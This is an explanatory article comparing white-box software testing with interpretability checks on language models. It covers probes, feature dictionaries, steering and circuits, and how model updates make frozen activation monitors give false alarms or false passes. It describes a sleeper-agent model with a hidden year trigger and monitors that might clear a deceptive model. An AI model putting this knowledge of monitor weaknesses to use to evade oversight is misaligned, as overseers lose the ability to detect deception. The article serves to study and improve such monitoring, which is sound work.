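# White-box tests and model internals: do interpretability-based evaluations break when a model is retrained?

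## What is a white-box test, and what would one be for a language model?

White-box testing uses knowledge of how a program works inside to test it. In black-box testing, also called behavioural testing, the tester looks only at the program's inputs and outputs and compares them with what the program should do.

The contrast depends on the difference between a specification, which defines what a system must do but not how, and an implementation, which is the particular code that does it. "Put these names in alphabetical order" is a specification, and dozens of sorting methods satisfy it. A behavioural test gives a sorting program a jumbled list and compares the output with the correct order. A white-box test of the same program might check that it starts by splitting the list in half, which only some sorting methods do.

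Programmers often refactor working code, which means rewriting it to make it faster or easier to read while trying not to change what it does. ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), the introductory syllabus of an international body that certifies software testers, notes that black-box (behavioural) tests stay useful if the implementation changes but the required behaviour doesn't. Accounts of white-box tests usually list two drawbacks. One is that they fail when the implementation changes, even though the program still does its job. Engineers at Google call such tests brittle. The other, more serious drawback is that a white-box test can keep passing after a rewrite breaks the program, because the internal detail it checks hasn't changed. *Testing Implementation Details* (Dodds, 2018) demonstrates both problems with one small piece of web-page code. The usual advice to programmers, as in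 the Google Testing Blog (2013), is to test behaviour rather than implementation.

Not every white-box test has these faults. Under ISTQB's definition, a test can count as white-box even if the tester uses the code only to choose inputs, for example by writing one that reaches a branch no other test has reached. Such a test can still judge the program purely by its output. The faults affect tests whose result depends on an internal detail, which is always true of a check of a language model's internals.

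Despite their drawbacks, white-box tests are useful because they take the whole implementation into account, which according to ISTQB helps testers find defects even when the specification is vague, outdated or incomplete. A language model's specification is extremely incomplete, since no developer has written down what a chatbot should do with every possible prompt. So researchers have built checks that examine a model's internals, and some developers have deployed them. But when developers retrain the model, these checks may have the same two drawbacks as other white-box tests. They could fail a retrained model that is fine or, worse, pass one that isn't.

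### What there is to inspect

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It first looks up a vector for each token in the text. A vector is a list of numbers, often several thousand long in current models. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward block (also called an MLP, for multi-layer perceptron), which processes each position separately.

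Both blocks add their output to the vector; they don't replace it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the vector after attention has made its contribution (the formula leaves out some rescaling steps). Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Its value at one layer and one token position is an activation, and most of the checks that matter for the question start from activations. After the last layer the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

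A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training sets, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next, whereas the model computes new activations for every prompt. The weights are roughly like a program's code, and the activations are like the values of its variables while it runs, except that nobody wrote the weights and the variables have no names. A single number in the residual stream need not stand for anything, because, as Barez and colleagues explain, no operation there singles out the individual axes, so the model may represent a concept along any direction in the space. Anyone who wants to check for the concept has to find its direction first.

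A behavioural test of a language model compares its answers to prompts with what the developer specified. A white-box test is any evaluation whose result depends on the model's activations, features extracted from them, or its circuits. Four kinds of white-box test are common.

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts a property from an activation $h$. The researcher runs labelled prompts (for example, harmful and harmless ones) through the model and fits a direction $w$ and an offset $b$ so that the score $w \cdot h + b$ is high for one group and low for the other. *Mechanist* (2026) stresses in its catalogue of methods that fitting the probe does not change the model.

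A feature dictionary, or sparse autoencoder, is an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual size of this set as 16 to 128 times the length of the activation. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises heavy use of the directions. People then read the passages on which a direction is most active and label it, for example as "legal language". A test can then monitor the directions whose labels sound worrying.

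A circuit is the subset of a model's components, and the connections between them, that produces one behaviour. The components may be attention heads, whole feed-forward blocks or features from a dictionary. Researchers commonly accept a proposed circuit if it recovers the full model's performance on prompts that call for the behaviour.

Steering and ablation tests intervene in the model's computation. To steer a model, researchers add a multiple of some direction to its activations and check whether the output shifts as predicted. In ablation, they set a component's output to zero or to its average and see what the model can no longer do. A related method, patching, replaces an activation with one from a different prompt.

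*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes probing as a test of whether a property is encoded, patching as a test of whether a component causes a behaviour, and circuit analysis as a way to find the algorithm that leads from input to output. Each method also depends on assumptions about the model, which become important once the model changes.

An example retold by Barez and colleagues shows why it can help to examine a model's internals. A "sleeper agent" is a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears in its prompt. The one in the example is harmless when the prompt gives the year as 2023 but follows a hidden, dangerous policy when the year is 2024. A behavioural test that never mentions 2024 would miss this. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) took short exchanges in which the model was asked whether it was doing something dangerous, averaged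 its activations for the answer "yes", and subtracted the average for "no". The difference gave them a single direction in the model's activations, which separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, although they had built it without the trigger or any example of the bad behaviour.

### How a model changes after someone has made the check

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) observes that developers often update a model without retraining its activation monitor, a probe run on the model while it is in use. A frozen probe is one fitted on one version of a model and applied unchanged to another. It is stale if it has lost accuracy because the model changed.

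"Update" covers very different operations. From the smallest change to the largest, they are roughly these:

1. Quantisation stores the model's numbers at lower precision, for instance 4 bits per weight instead of 16. A model with seven billion weights then shrinks from 14 gigabytes to about 3.5, and most of its weights shift slightly, to a value that the coarser scale allows.
2. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a cheap form of fine-tuning, which means further training of an existing model. The developer freezes the old weights and adds to chosen weight matrices the product of two thin matrices, and training changes only the thin ones. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, uses adapters of rank 16; for a matrix of 4,000 by 4,000 that means 128,000 new numbers beside 16 million old ones. The developer can keep the adapter separate or merge it into the weights. QLoRA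 trains the same kind of adapter on top of a quantised model.
3. Full fine-tuning starts from the old weights and lets training change all of them.
4. Reinforcement learning can change all of them too, but it works from rewards and not from model answers to copy. The model produces answers, some procedure scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.
5. Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The student may have fewer layers and shorter vectors than the teacher, in which case the teacher's probe can't even run on it, because the probe has one coefficient for each number in the old activation.
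6. A new model trained from scratch starts from random weights. It may share a design and much of its training data with the old model, and nothing else.

A successor is a model made from an earlier one by fine-tuning or distillation. The list is ordered roughly by how much of the old model the developer keeps. This doesn't measure how far the activations move, and a short run of reinforcement learning may well disturb a model less than a long fine-tuning.

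The comparison with refactoring also fits some of these changes better than others. Quantisation, and more loosely distillation, aims to produce the same behaviour from a model that needs fewer resources to run. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are usually meant to change behaviour. If a check fails after fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, the check may be out of date, or the model may have lost the property the check was meant to protect.

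### Scores, thresholds and alarms

A probe produces a score, and someone has to choose a threshold above which the probe raises an alarm. Suppose a probe for harmful requests gives four harmful prompts the scores 10, 8, 6 and 3, and five harmless prompts the scores 7, 4, 2, 1 and 0. With a threshold of 5, the probe catches three of the four harmful prompts, so its recall is 75%. It also raises an alarm on one of the five harmless prompts, so its false-alarm rate is 20%. Raising the threshold to 7.5 would remove the false alarm but reduce recall to 50%.

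AUC (the area under a curve that plots recall against the false-alarm rate) summarizes the probe's performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one. In the example, the harmful prompt scores higher in 17 of the 20 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.85. Random scoring would give an AUC of about 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1. The sleeper-agent probe had an AUC above 0.99.

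AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can miss a failure that matters a great deal in use. Suppose an update lowers every score in the example by 4. The order doesn't change, so the AUC is still 0.85, but with the threshold left at 5, the probe now detects one in four harmful prompts.

The false-alarm rate usually has to be very low because most traffic to a deployed model is harmless. At a rate of 1%, a million harmless prompts a day would set off 10,000 false alarms. Duan therefore reports a probe's recall at false-alarm rates of 1% and 5%, in addition to its AUC.

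Duan calls that rate the false-positive rate, as most of machine learning does, but writing on software testing uses the term in two opposite ways. NIST's *False Positive*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, covers an alert that wrongly reports a vulnerability and a test that declares a working component faulty. imbus' *false negative result*, an entry from the ISTQB glossary, is consistent with this, defining a false negative as a result that misses a defect. Dodds reverses the terms, calling a test that breaks on working code a false negative and a test that passes on broken code a false positive. Neither usage is a mistake, because Dodds uses "positive" to mean that the test passed, while NIST uses it to mean that the test found something.

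Two plainer terms avoid the clash. A false failure is a check that fails although the property it is meant to verify holds, and a false pass is a check that passes although the property does not hold. For a probe that screens prompts, the property is harmlessness, so an alarm on a harmless prompt is a false failure and no alarm on a harmful one is a false pass. The terms also apply to a verdict on a whole model. If an evaluator clears a deceptive model because an outdated probe found no deception, that is a false pass.

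## Why do white-box software tests break, and how can they pass when the code is wrong?

Suppose a bank's rule is that it refuses any withdrawal above an account's limit and pays out any other. A programmer puts the comparison in a small routine, `within_limit`, which `withdraw` calls before it pays:

```python
def within_limit(account, amount):
    return amount <= account.limit

def withdraw(account, amount):
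    if not within_limit(account, amount):
        return False
    account.balance -= amount
    return True
```

The programmer then writes a white-box test. It wraps `within_limit` in a recorder that counts calls, withdraws 100 from an account with a limit of 200, and asserts that the call took place:

```python
def test_withdraw_checks_limit():
    account = Account(balance=500, limit=200)
    with patch("bank.within_limit", wraps=within_limit) as check:
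        withdraw(account, 100)
    check.assert_called_once()
```

Later a colleague decides that one comparison doesn't need its own routine and writes it inline:

```python
def withdraw(account, amount):
    if amount > account.limit:
        return False
    account.balance -= amount
    return True
```

Customers get exactly the same result as before, but the test fails, because `withdraw` no longer calls `within_limit`. That is a false failure. Now suppose the colleague had instead made this mistake:

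```python
def withdraw(account, amount):
    within_limit(account, amount)
    account.balance -= amount
    return True
```

This version calls the routine, ignores the result and pays out any amount at all. The test passes, which is a false pass. A behavioural test avoids both errors by trying one withdrawal above the limit and one below it, and looking at what happens to the money:

```python
def test_withdraw_respects_limit():
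    account = Account(balance=500, limit=200)
    assert withdraw(account, 300) is False
    assert account.balance == 500
    assert withdraw(account, 100) is True
    assert account.balance == 400
```

| Version of `withdraw` | Obeys the bank's rule? | White-box test | Behavioural test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Passes | Passes |
| Comparison written inline | Yes | Fails | Passes |
| Result ignored | No | Passes | Fails |

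The white-box test checks a mechanism (the call) as a proxy for the requirement (the limit). The proxy worked in the original code because `withdraw` acted on the call's result and no other code compared the amount with the limit, so the call was both sufficient and necessary to enforce the limit. The test checks neither condition. It fails if the comparison is written inline, even though the code still enforces the limit, and it passes if `withdraw` makes the call but ignores the result, even though the limit is no longer enforced.

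A stricter white-box test would fix only one of these problems. The programmer could replace `within_limit` with a stand-in, called a mock, that always returns "no", and assert that `withdraw` then refuses to pay. That test would catch the version that ignores the result, but it would still fail the inline version. It would also keep passing if someone later broke the real `within_limit`, because it never runs the real one. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, point out that a test with mocks gives assurance only while the mocks match the real code, which they may stop doing as the code changes. They examined 1.2 million commits (saved sets of changes) from 2025 and found that 36% of the test commits by AI coding agents added mocks, compared with 26% of other test commits. They counted every kind of stand-in, including harmless ones, so these figures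 don't show how often mocks mislead programmers or agents.

### How often correct code fails

The best evidence from ordinary software projects comes from continuous integration, in which a server rebuilds a program and runs all its tests whenever a developer uploads a change. In *Measuring the Cost of Regression Testing in Practice*, Labuschagne, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2017) studied 61 Java projects that used it. They looked for builds that failed once between two builds that passed, because the developer's repair then shows what had been wrong. They reran each failed build three times to exclude flaky tests, which pass or fail at random, leaving 815 failures.

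In 58.7% of these failures the developer changed only the program, so the test had presumably found a bug. In 19.3% the developer changed only the tests. In the other 22.0% the developer changed both, and Labuschagne and colleagues split these cases between the two causes according to how many of the changed lines were in test files. They thus attributed 74% of all the failures to bugs in the program and 26% to incorrect or obsolete tests.

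The 26% covers failures with many different causes, so it isn't the rate of false failures from white-box tests. When Labuschagne and colleagues examined seven of the least useful tests by hand, the causes varied, and included a test that relied on the database ignoring capital letters and some new tests that had never passed. In 6.0% of the failures, or about 49, a change to the program alone broke a test and a change to the test alone fixed it, which is the pattern closest to the withdrawal example. This figure is also imprecise. It includes cases where the old test was right to fail, because some of those developers will have changed the program's behaviour on purpose. It also omits tests that broke because a rewrite deleted a routine they called, since a Java test like that doesn't compile, and the study counted builds that didn't compile as errors rather than test failures.

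Pinto, Sinha and Orso (2012), in *Understanding Myths and Realities of Test-Suite Evolution*, did include those cases, because they ran each version's tests against the next version of the program. Across six Java programs they found 17,427 changes to tests, of which 1,121 were repairs, meaning that the old test failed on the new program and the edited test passed. Fewer than 10% of the repairs changed only the assertions, the lines that specify the expected result. Far more often, developers had to change how the test called the program. In one repair to a test for the code-analysis tool PMD, they added a call and removed an argument but left the expected result at nine tokens.

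Behavioural tests can break like this too, since every test has to call the program somehow. Developers deleted 1,594 failing tests, more than they repaired, and over 92% of those deleted had failed because they no longer compiled. Pinto and colleagues read 30 of the deleted tests that still ran but failed, and all 30 were obsolete.

In project histories, the requirement often changes along with the code. SWE-bench, a benchmark for AI coding agents, comes closer to a controlled experiment because many different programs attempt the same task. Each task describes a real problem in an open-source project. The agent writes a patch (a change to the code), and hidden tests check whether it works. The project's own developers wrote those tests to accompany one particular fix.

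OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports a review of 1,699 of these tasks by 93 software developers. They flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject a valid solution. That figure is high partly by design, since three people reviewed each task and one serious objection was enough to flag it. In one flagged task, the description says only that a function ignores one of its options. The test passes only if the code gives a warning in the exact words the project's developers chose in a discussion the agent can't see. OpenAI kept 500 tasks with no serious flag and called the set SWE-bench Verified.

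Even that set had many faulty tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required specific implementation details and so rejected working solutions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that were not in the task description.

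One task in the audit has the same problem as the inline withdrawal. The task is to make a diagram tool read type hints, which are notes in Python code about what kind of value a variable holds. The original developers' fix happened to include a new helper function, `get_annotation`, and the test file imports that function by name. A patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails before the test checks anything.

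OpenAI picked the 138 tasks because a model kept failing them, so the 35.5% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But it comes to about 49 tasks, or roughly 10% of the 500, even if every other task were sound. A model can also pass a test tied to one implementation by knowing that implementation. One task in the audit has tests that require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't specify. GPT-5.2 solved the task, and its written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes.

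A more recent estimate covers every task. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, had two language models read each task's description and tests, and counted the task as overspecified only if both models judged that some reasonable correct fix would fail. On tasks that people had already assessed, this method caught 89% of the overspecified ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor.

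Most of the flags on Verified concern visible behaviour that the description leaves open, such as the wording of a message. Only 39 of the 117 flagged tasks have the white-box fault, meaning that their tests depend on how the fix was written. These 39 tasks are 8% of the benchmark, close to the 10% implied by OpenAI's audit. In Pro, 115 tasks (16%) were flagged for this fault, although nobody has measured the method's rate of wrong flags there.

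Aggarwal and Hu then had a language model loosen the flagged tests on Verified and reran 2,186 patches that had failed them. Of these, 61% passed. As a control, they made the same model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches on those tasks passed. Most of that 29% came from five tasks. Aggarwal and Hu inspected some of the patches and found that, in four of the five tasks, the patches fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the original test had rightly covered. The 61% therefore probably includes some bad patches. Loosening a strict test can remove false failures but introduce false passes.

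### How often wrong code passes

Project histories reveal few false passes because developers have little reason to repair a test that passes. To find them, researchers have to break a program on purpose and see whether any test fails.

In *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods*, Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2018) took 28,808 methods (Java's term for routines) that the tests of 21 projects were known to run. They deleted the entire contents of one method at a time, substituting a fixed return value where the method had to return something, and reran the tests. Every test still passed for 2,540 of the methods, or 9%. The share ranged from 1% to 46% across projects.

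One of these methods, `prepareSocket` in Amazon's software kit for its cloud services, is meant to set which security protocols a network connection uses. The tests replaced the connection with a mock and put the assertion inside the mock, in the routine that receives the list of protocols. When `prepareSocket` was emptied, nothing called that routine, so the assertion never ran and the tests passed. Vera-Pérez and colleagues proposed having the mock record the list and the tests check it afterwards. Amazon's developers accepted the change.

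The 9% measures how often tests run code without checking what it does, which is a wider problem than white-box testing. Some cases involve no mocks or internals. For example, a test in another project checked a class that copies data to two destinations by asserting that the two copies matched. The test still passed after the researchers emptied the copying method, because both destinations were empty. When the researchers went through 101 such methods with the developers of three projects, the developers thought only 30 deserved more testing.

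SWE-bench also has false passes. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests for Verified and ran them on 11,041 previously passing patches from the top 30 agents. The new tests rejected 2,184 patches (19.78%), and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In one task, the program has to convert a database password to text before passing it on. The original test uses only a password that is already text, so 25 patches that leave out the conversion pass it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, some because their tests are too strict and others because their tests check too little of the requested feature.

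The password test is behavioural, so checking only outputs doesn't prevent false passes. But this test is much easier to fix, because one more input, a password that is a number, exposes all 25 bad patches. No extra input would help the white-box test of `withdraw`, because the version that ignores the limit calls `within_limit` every time.

### Using the code without testing for it

Engineers haven't given up looking at the code. What they have mostly done is change what they use it for.

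The simplest step is to test through a program's public interface, meaning the routines that other programs are supposed to call. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) defines a refactoring as successful if the new program compiles and its public routines have the same observable effects as before. If `withdraw` is public and `within_limit` is a private helper, then moving the comparison from `within_limit` into `withdraw` is a successful refactoring, and tests that call only `withdraw` survive it. Those tests still depend on the name and arguments of `withdraw`. Developers do change public interfaces, as the PMD repair shows, but they have reason to do so sparingly because each change breaks other people's programs as well as the tests.

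Testing a program from outside doesn't show how much of its code the tests run. To address this in aviation, the aircraft software standard DO-178C has engineers write tests from the requirements, which determine what counts as a correct result. Engineers then measure coverage, the proportion of the code that those tests run. For the most critical software, they must use a demanding measure called modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. NASA's *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* gives certifiers a five-step method for checking a claim of MC/DC by hand.

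MC/DC asks the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose `withdraw` pays only if the amount is within the limit and the account isn't frozen. Three tests are enough:

| Within limit? | Frozen? | Pays? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes |
| No | No | No |
| Yes | Yes | No |

The top two rows differ only in the limit, and the top and bottom rows differ only in the freeze. If the written requirements didn't mention frozen accounts, no test based on them would freeze an account, and the coverage report would show a condition that never affected the outcome. An engineer would then have to find out whether the requirements are incomplete or the code does something nobody asked for. The engineer uses the code only to judge the tests, not to decide whether the program is right. If someone rewrites `withdraw`, the engineer measures coverage again on the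 new code, but the expected results don't change.

Coverage measures whether code ran, not whether a test checked the result. The white-box test of `withdraw` runs every line of the version that ignores the limit. Tests also covered all 2,540 methods that Vera-Pérez and colleagues could empty without any test failing. *Descartes* (2018), which presents the tool used in that study, distinguishes coverage, which assesses only a test's inputs, from mutation testing, which also assesses what the test checks.

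In mutation testing, a tool plants small faults in a program, one at a time, and runs the tests on each faulty copy, or mutant. The mutation score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{mutants that make at least one test fail}}{\text{all mutants}}.$$

One mutant of the bank's code might change `<=` to `<` in `within_limit`, so that the bank wrongly refuses a withdrawal of exactly 200. The behavioural test given earlier tries 300 and 100, so it passes this mutant. The programmer now knows to add a withdrawal of exactly 200. The version that ignores the limit also amounts to a mutant, one that makes the behavioural test fail and the white-box test pass. (Evaluators can do something similar to a language model, by planting a behaviour in it to see whether a check finds it.)

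The main drawback of mutation testing is the computing time it takes, since a large program has a vast number of possible mutants and each needs its own run of the tests. Vera-Pérez and colleagues emptied whole methods instead, which is called extreme mutation. *Extreme mutation testing in practice* (2021) notes that this needs far fewer mutants but finds weaknesses in less detail. For example, it would not have produced the change from `<=` to `<`.

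Some mutants aren't faults. Replacing `amount <= account.limit` with `not (amount > account.limit)` changes the code but not its behaviour. Such mutants are usually a nuisance, because they lower the score even though no test should fail on them. Yu and colleagues used them to check the tests themselves. They had a language model write altered versions of each correct patch, and had three models vote on whether each version was still correct. A test was too weak if a wrong version passed it, and too strict if a correct version failed it. This procedure extends the withdrawal example by trying both harmless and harmful rewrites on every test, though it relies on the models' votes to tell them apart.

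### When the requirement is about the inside

Testing only behaviour is not enough for some software, because how the program reaches its answer also matters. For example, a program might check a secret 16-byte code attached to a message. The obvious method compares the bytes in order and stops at the first mismatch. It gives the right answer for every input, so it passes any test that checks only answers. But it takes slightly longer when more of the leading bytes are right. An attacker who can measure this precisely could find the code one byte at a time, in at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 attempts, instead of up to 2¹²⁸ by blind guessing.

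Cryptographic code therefore often has to meet the extra requirement that its running time not depend on the secret. Testers can measure the time from outside, but other activity on the machine can easily hide a difference of a few nanoseconds. It is more reliable to inspect the compiled program for branches and memory lookups that depend on the secret. This kind of test uses only internals, but it still checks a requirement in the specification.

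Wiping secrets from memory is a similar case. A program that has finished with an encryption key should overwrite it so that a crash report or a later bug can't reveal it. The program's ordinary output is the same whether or not it does this, so a tester has to look inside. But compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, often remove steps that seem to have no effect, including overwriting memory that the program never reads again. A test that only checks that the program calls its wiping routine can then pass while the key is still in memory. That test has the same fault as the test of `withdraw`, even though the requirement here is about internals. A test that reads the memory afterwards would avoid this fault.

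The white-box withdrawal test would check a real requirement if a regulator ordered the bank to send every limit decision through `within_limit` so that each one is logged for auditors. The inline version would then break the rules, and the test should fail it. The bank would still need the behavioural test, because the version that calls `within_limit` but ignores the result would log every decision correctly while paying out any amount.

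## What does a check of a model's internals take for granted?

The white-box test of `withdraw` depended on one fact about the code, that the call to `within_limit` enforced the limit. A check of a language model's internals depends on many more facts, most of them numbers measured on one version of the model.

### A frozen probe as a formula

Write $a(x)$ for the activation that a model computes for prompt $x$ at a chosen layer and token position. In this notation, a probe's score is

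$$s(x) = w \cdot a(x) + b,$$

and its alarm threshold is $T$. Duan treats an update as an operation that turns a model $M$ into a model $M'$ with the same architecture and the same way of splitting text into tokens, so that layer 12 of one still corresponds to layer 12 of the other. The new model computes a different activation, $a'(x)$, for the same prompt, while $w$, $b$ and $T$ stay as they were. The score therefore changes by

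$$s'(x) - s(x) = w \cdot \big(a'(x) - a(x)\big).$$

An update can affect the probe's alarms only through this product. Using the probe assumes that the activations stay stable enough for it, which Duan calls an "implicit contract".

The formula hides some other choices that a frozen probe keeps. One is the scaling. Researchers usually subtract each coordinate's mean from the activation and divide by its standard deviation before they fit a probe, and they measure both on the old model. ($w$ and $b$ can absorb this step, so the formula still holds.)

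A check also takes the token position for granted. Duan reads the last token of the prompt, while Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, averages over the last eight. Chat models also wrap each prompt in a template, and developers sometimes change the template along with the weights. Llama 3.1's template, for example, adds a block of default text that Llama 3's didn't have, so the model processes different text even if the user types the same words.

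The threshold can depend on very little data. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set the threshold so that 1% of harmless prompts would trigger an alarm. With 1,000 such prompts, that puts it near the tenth-highest score. Using a threshold also assumes that future prompts will resemble the ones used to set it. Tsatsos chose thresholds that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in one test set, but the same thresholds caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another, although the models hadn't changed.

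### What the other checks fix

| Check | Where it reads or acts | What stays fixed | What decides the result | Assumed link to behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alarm | One layer, at one token or averaged over several | Direction, offset, scaling | Threshold on the score | A high score goes with the property |
| Dictionary-feature alarm | One layer, often the highest value in a transcript | The whole dictionary and its labels | Threshold on the feature's value | The feature still means what its label says |
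| Steering or ablation test | One or more layers, at some or all tokens | The added vector and its strength, or the removed component and its replacement | Size of the change in output | The vector or component still influences the behaviour |
| Circuit check | Listed heads, feed-forward blocks or features | The list, the connections, the prompts | Share of the full model's performance recovered | The listed components still do the work |

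Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the language model Claude Mythos Preview describes a real use of a dictionary-feature alarm. Anthropic trained the dictionary on a layer about two-thirds of the way through one snapshot (a saved version) of the model, then picked out features for concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour. While training continued, it sampled transcripts and flagged those in which a feature's highest value reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set. An automated pipeline then discarded groups of flagged transcripts in which the feature was active for harmless reasons, such as the model reading about the concept or writing fiction, and people reviewed the most worrying of the rest.

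In the simplest kind of dictionary, a feature's value is a probe score with negative values set to zero, so the formula above applies. But a dictionary also has to reconstruct the activation from its directions, and an update can make it fail at this. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) studies CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It reports that a dictionary made before ordinary fine-tuning "effectively collapses" afterwards, as measured by how much of the activations it leaves unexplained. A frozen dictionary can still be useful for studying an update. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) keeps one fixed so that any change in the features' values must come from the model. Such a change shows that the model's activations have changed, but not whether the features' old labels are still accurate.

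A steering test measures the effect on the model's output, so it tests the causal link that anyone relying on a probe alarm has to assume. Anthropic steers at every token position, sometimes at several layers. If an old vector stops having any effect on a new model, the model may have lost the mechanism or may now use a different direction. A feature's effect can also be more complicated than its label suggests. In an earlier version of Mythos Preview, features related to transgressive actions made such actions more likely in some contexts and less likely in others.

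Even a developer's published checks may have been run on a different version of the model from the one it releases. Anthropic ran these checks on several early versions of Mythos Preview and warns that the behaviours may not fully represent the final version. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, all the activations in the white-box analysis come from an early snapshot. Applying those findings to the released model assumes that they still hold after the rest of training.

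### The same answers in different coordinates

Suppose a model's final activation has two numbers, and the model scores the word "yes" as twice the first number plus the second. For some prompt the activation is (3, 1), so "yes" scores 7. A rebuilt version of the model doubles the first number for every prompt and scores "yes" as that doubled number plus the second. The activation is now (6, 1), and "yes" still scores 7. If the rebuilt model also halves the first number's weight when scoring every other word, it gives exactly the same answers as the original.

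A frozen probe that reads the first number, with a threshold of 5, did not flag this prompt before but does now. This is a false failure, like the one caused by writing the bank's comparison inline. Halving the probe's weight would restore every old score.

Suppose an old and a new model both compute their output scores linearly from their final activations, and give the same scores on every input. Lee and Kondor (2026) show in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* that, under mild conditions, an invertible linear map relates the two models' final activations (together with a constant shift, if the last step includes offsets). If $g$ maps the old activations to the new ones, a probe $f$ on the old model has an exact counterpart $f \circ g^{-1}$ on the new one, which undoes the change of coordinates before applying $f$. The old probe is not guaranteed to give the same readings if it is applied to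 the new model unchanged.

The theorem covers only the final layer, but most checks use an earlier one, where the layers above could compensate for a wider range of changes. How much this matters in practice depends on the update. Fine-tuning starts from the old coordinates and puts no particular pressure on the model to change them, whereas a model trained from random weights never had those coordinates.

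### Turns and shifts in numbers

Suppose the scores of safe and unsafe prompts follow two bell curves (Gaussians) with the same standard deviation, or spread, and the average unsafe prompt scores $d' = 2$ spreads above the average safe one. Pick one prompt of each kind at random. The difference between their scores has a mean of 2 spreads and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$ spreads, so the probability that the unsafe prompt scores higher is

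$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = \Phi(1.41) = 0.92,$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. A threshold 1.645 spreads above the safe average gives 5% false alarms and a recall of 64%.

Suppose the two classes form round clouds in activation space, with centres 2 spreads apart, and the probe's direction runs from one centre to the other. If an update turns the line between the centres by an angle $\theta$ but leaves the clouds' shape and distance unchanged, the centres are only $2\cos\theta$ spreads apart along the probe's old direction. The spread along that direction stays the same because a round cloud is equally wide in every direction. A turn of 30° therefore lowers $d'$ from 2 to 1.73.

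The table compares such turns with a uniform change in all the scores, on the assumption that a turn leaves the centre of the safe cloud in place.

| Change | $d'$ | AUC | False alarms | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.92 | 5% | 64% |
| Direction turns by 30° | 1.73 | 0.89 | 5% | 53% |
| Direction turns by 60° | 1 | 0.76 | 5% | 26% |
| All scores fall by one spread | 2 | 0.92 | 0.4% | 26% |
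| All scores rise by one spread | 2 | 0.92 | 26% | 91% |

A 60° turn and a fall of one spread reduce recall by the same amount, since both lower the average unsafe score by one spread. But only the turn lowers the AUC. Lowering the threshold by one spread completely reverses the effect of the fall, whereas after the turn no threshold on the old probe can give 64% recall with 5% false alarms.

Both kinds of change happen in practice. Tsatsos measured turns of 17° to 35° in real successor models, with little loss of AUC. Shire and Kim found that one update raised a probe's false-alarm rate from 1.01% to 15.12% and another cut recall from 74% to 37%, though AUC barely changed in either case.

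Real updates can stretch the scores as well as shift them. If every score's distance from the safe average grew by half, the scores would stay in the same order and the AUC would stay at 0.92, but false alarms would rise from 5% to 14%. Shire and Kim examined 120 combinations of update, dataset and layer in which the false-alarm rate had clearly changed. A shift alone accounted for the change to within a factor of 1.5 in 32 combinations, and a shift plus a stretch did so in 103.

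### Movement that the probe doesn't read

The calculation for turns assumed that the clouds stay the same distance apart. If that distance changes, a large turn can be harmless. Suppose activations have two coordinates and the probe uses only the first. The safe cloud is centred on (0, 0) and the unsafe cloud on (2, 0). An update then moves the unsafe cloud to (2, 3). This turns the line between the centres by 56°, but the average unsafe prompt still scores 2, and the probe works as well as before.

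A new probe could do better, because the centres are now 3.6 spreads apart. The old probe captures only 55% of that separation (the cosine of 56°), but it still separates the centres as well as it did before. So the angle alone doesn't show whether a frozen probe has become worse. The measured angle also depends on how the coordinates are scaled. Tsatsos rescales both models' activations by the old model's standard deviations before comparing directions. Without this rescaling, a few very large coordinates dominate, and for one pair of models the cosine ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on the prompts.

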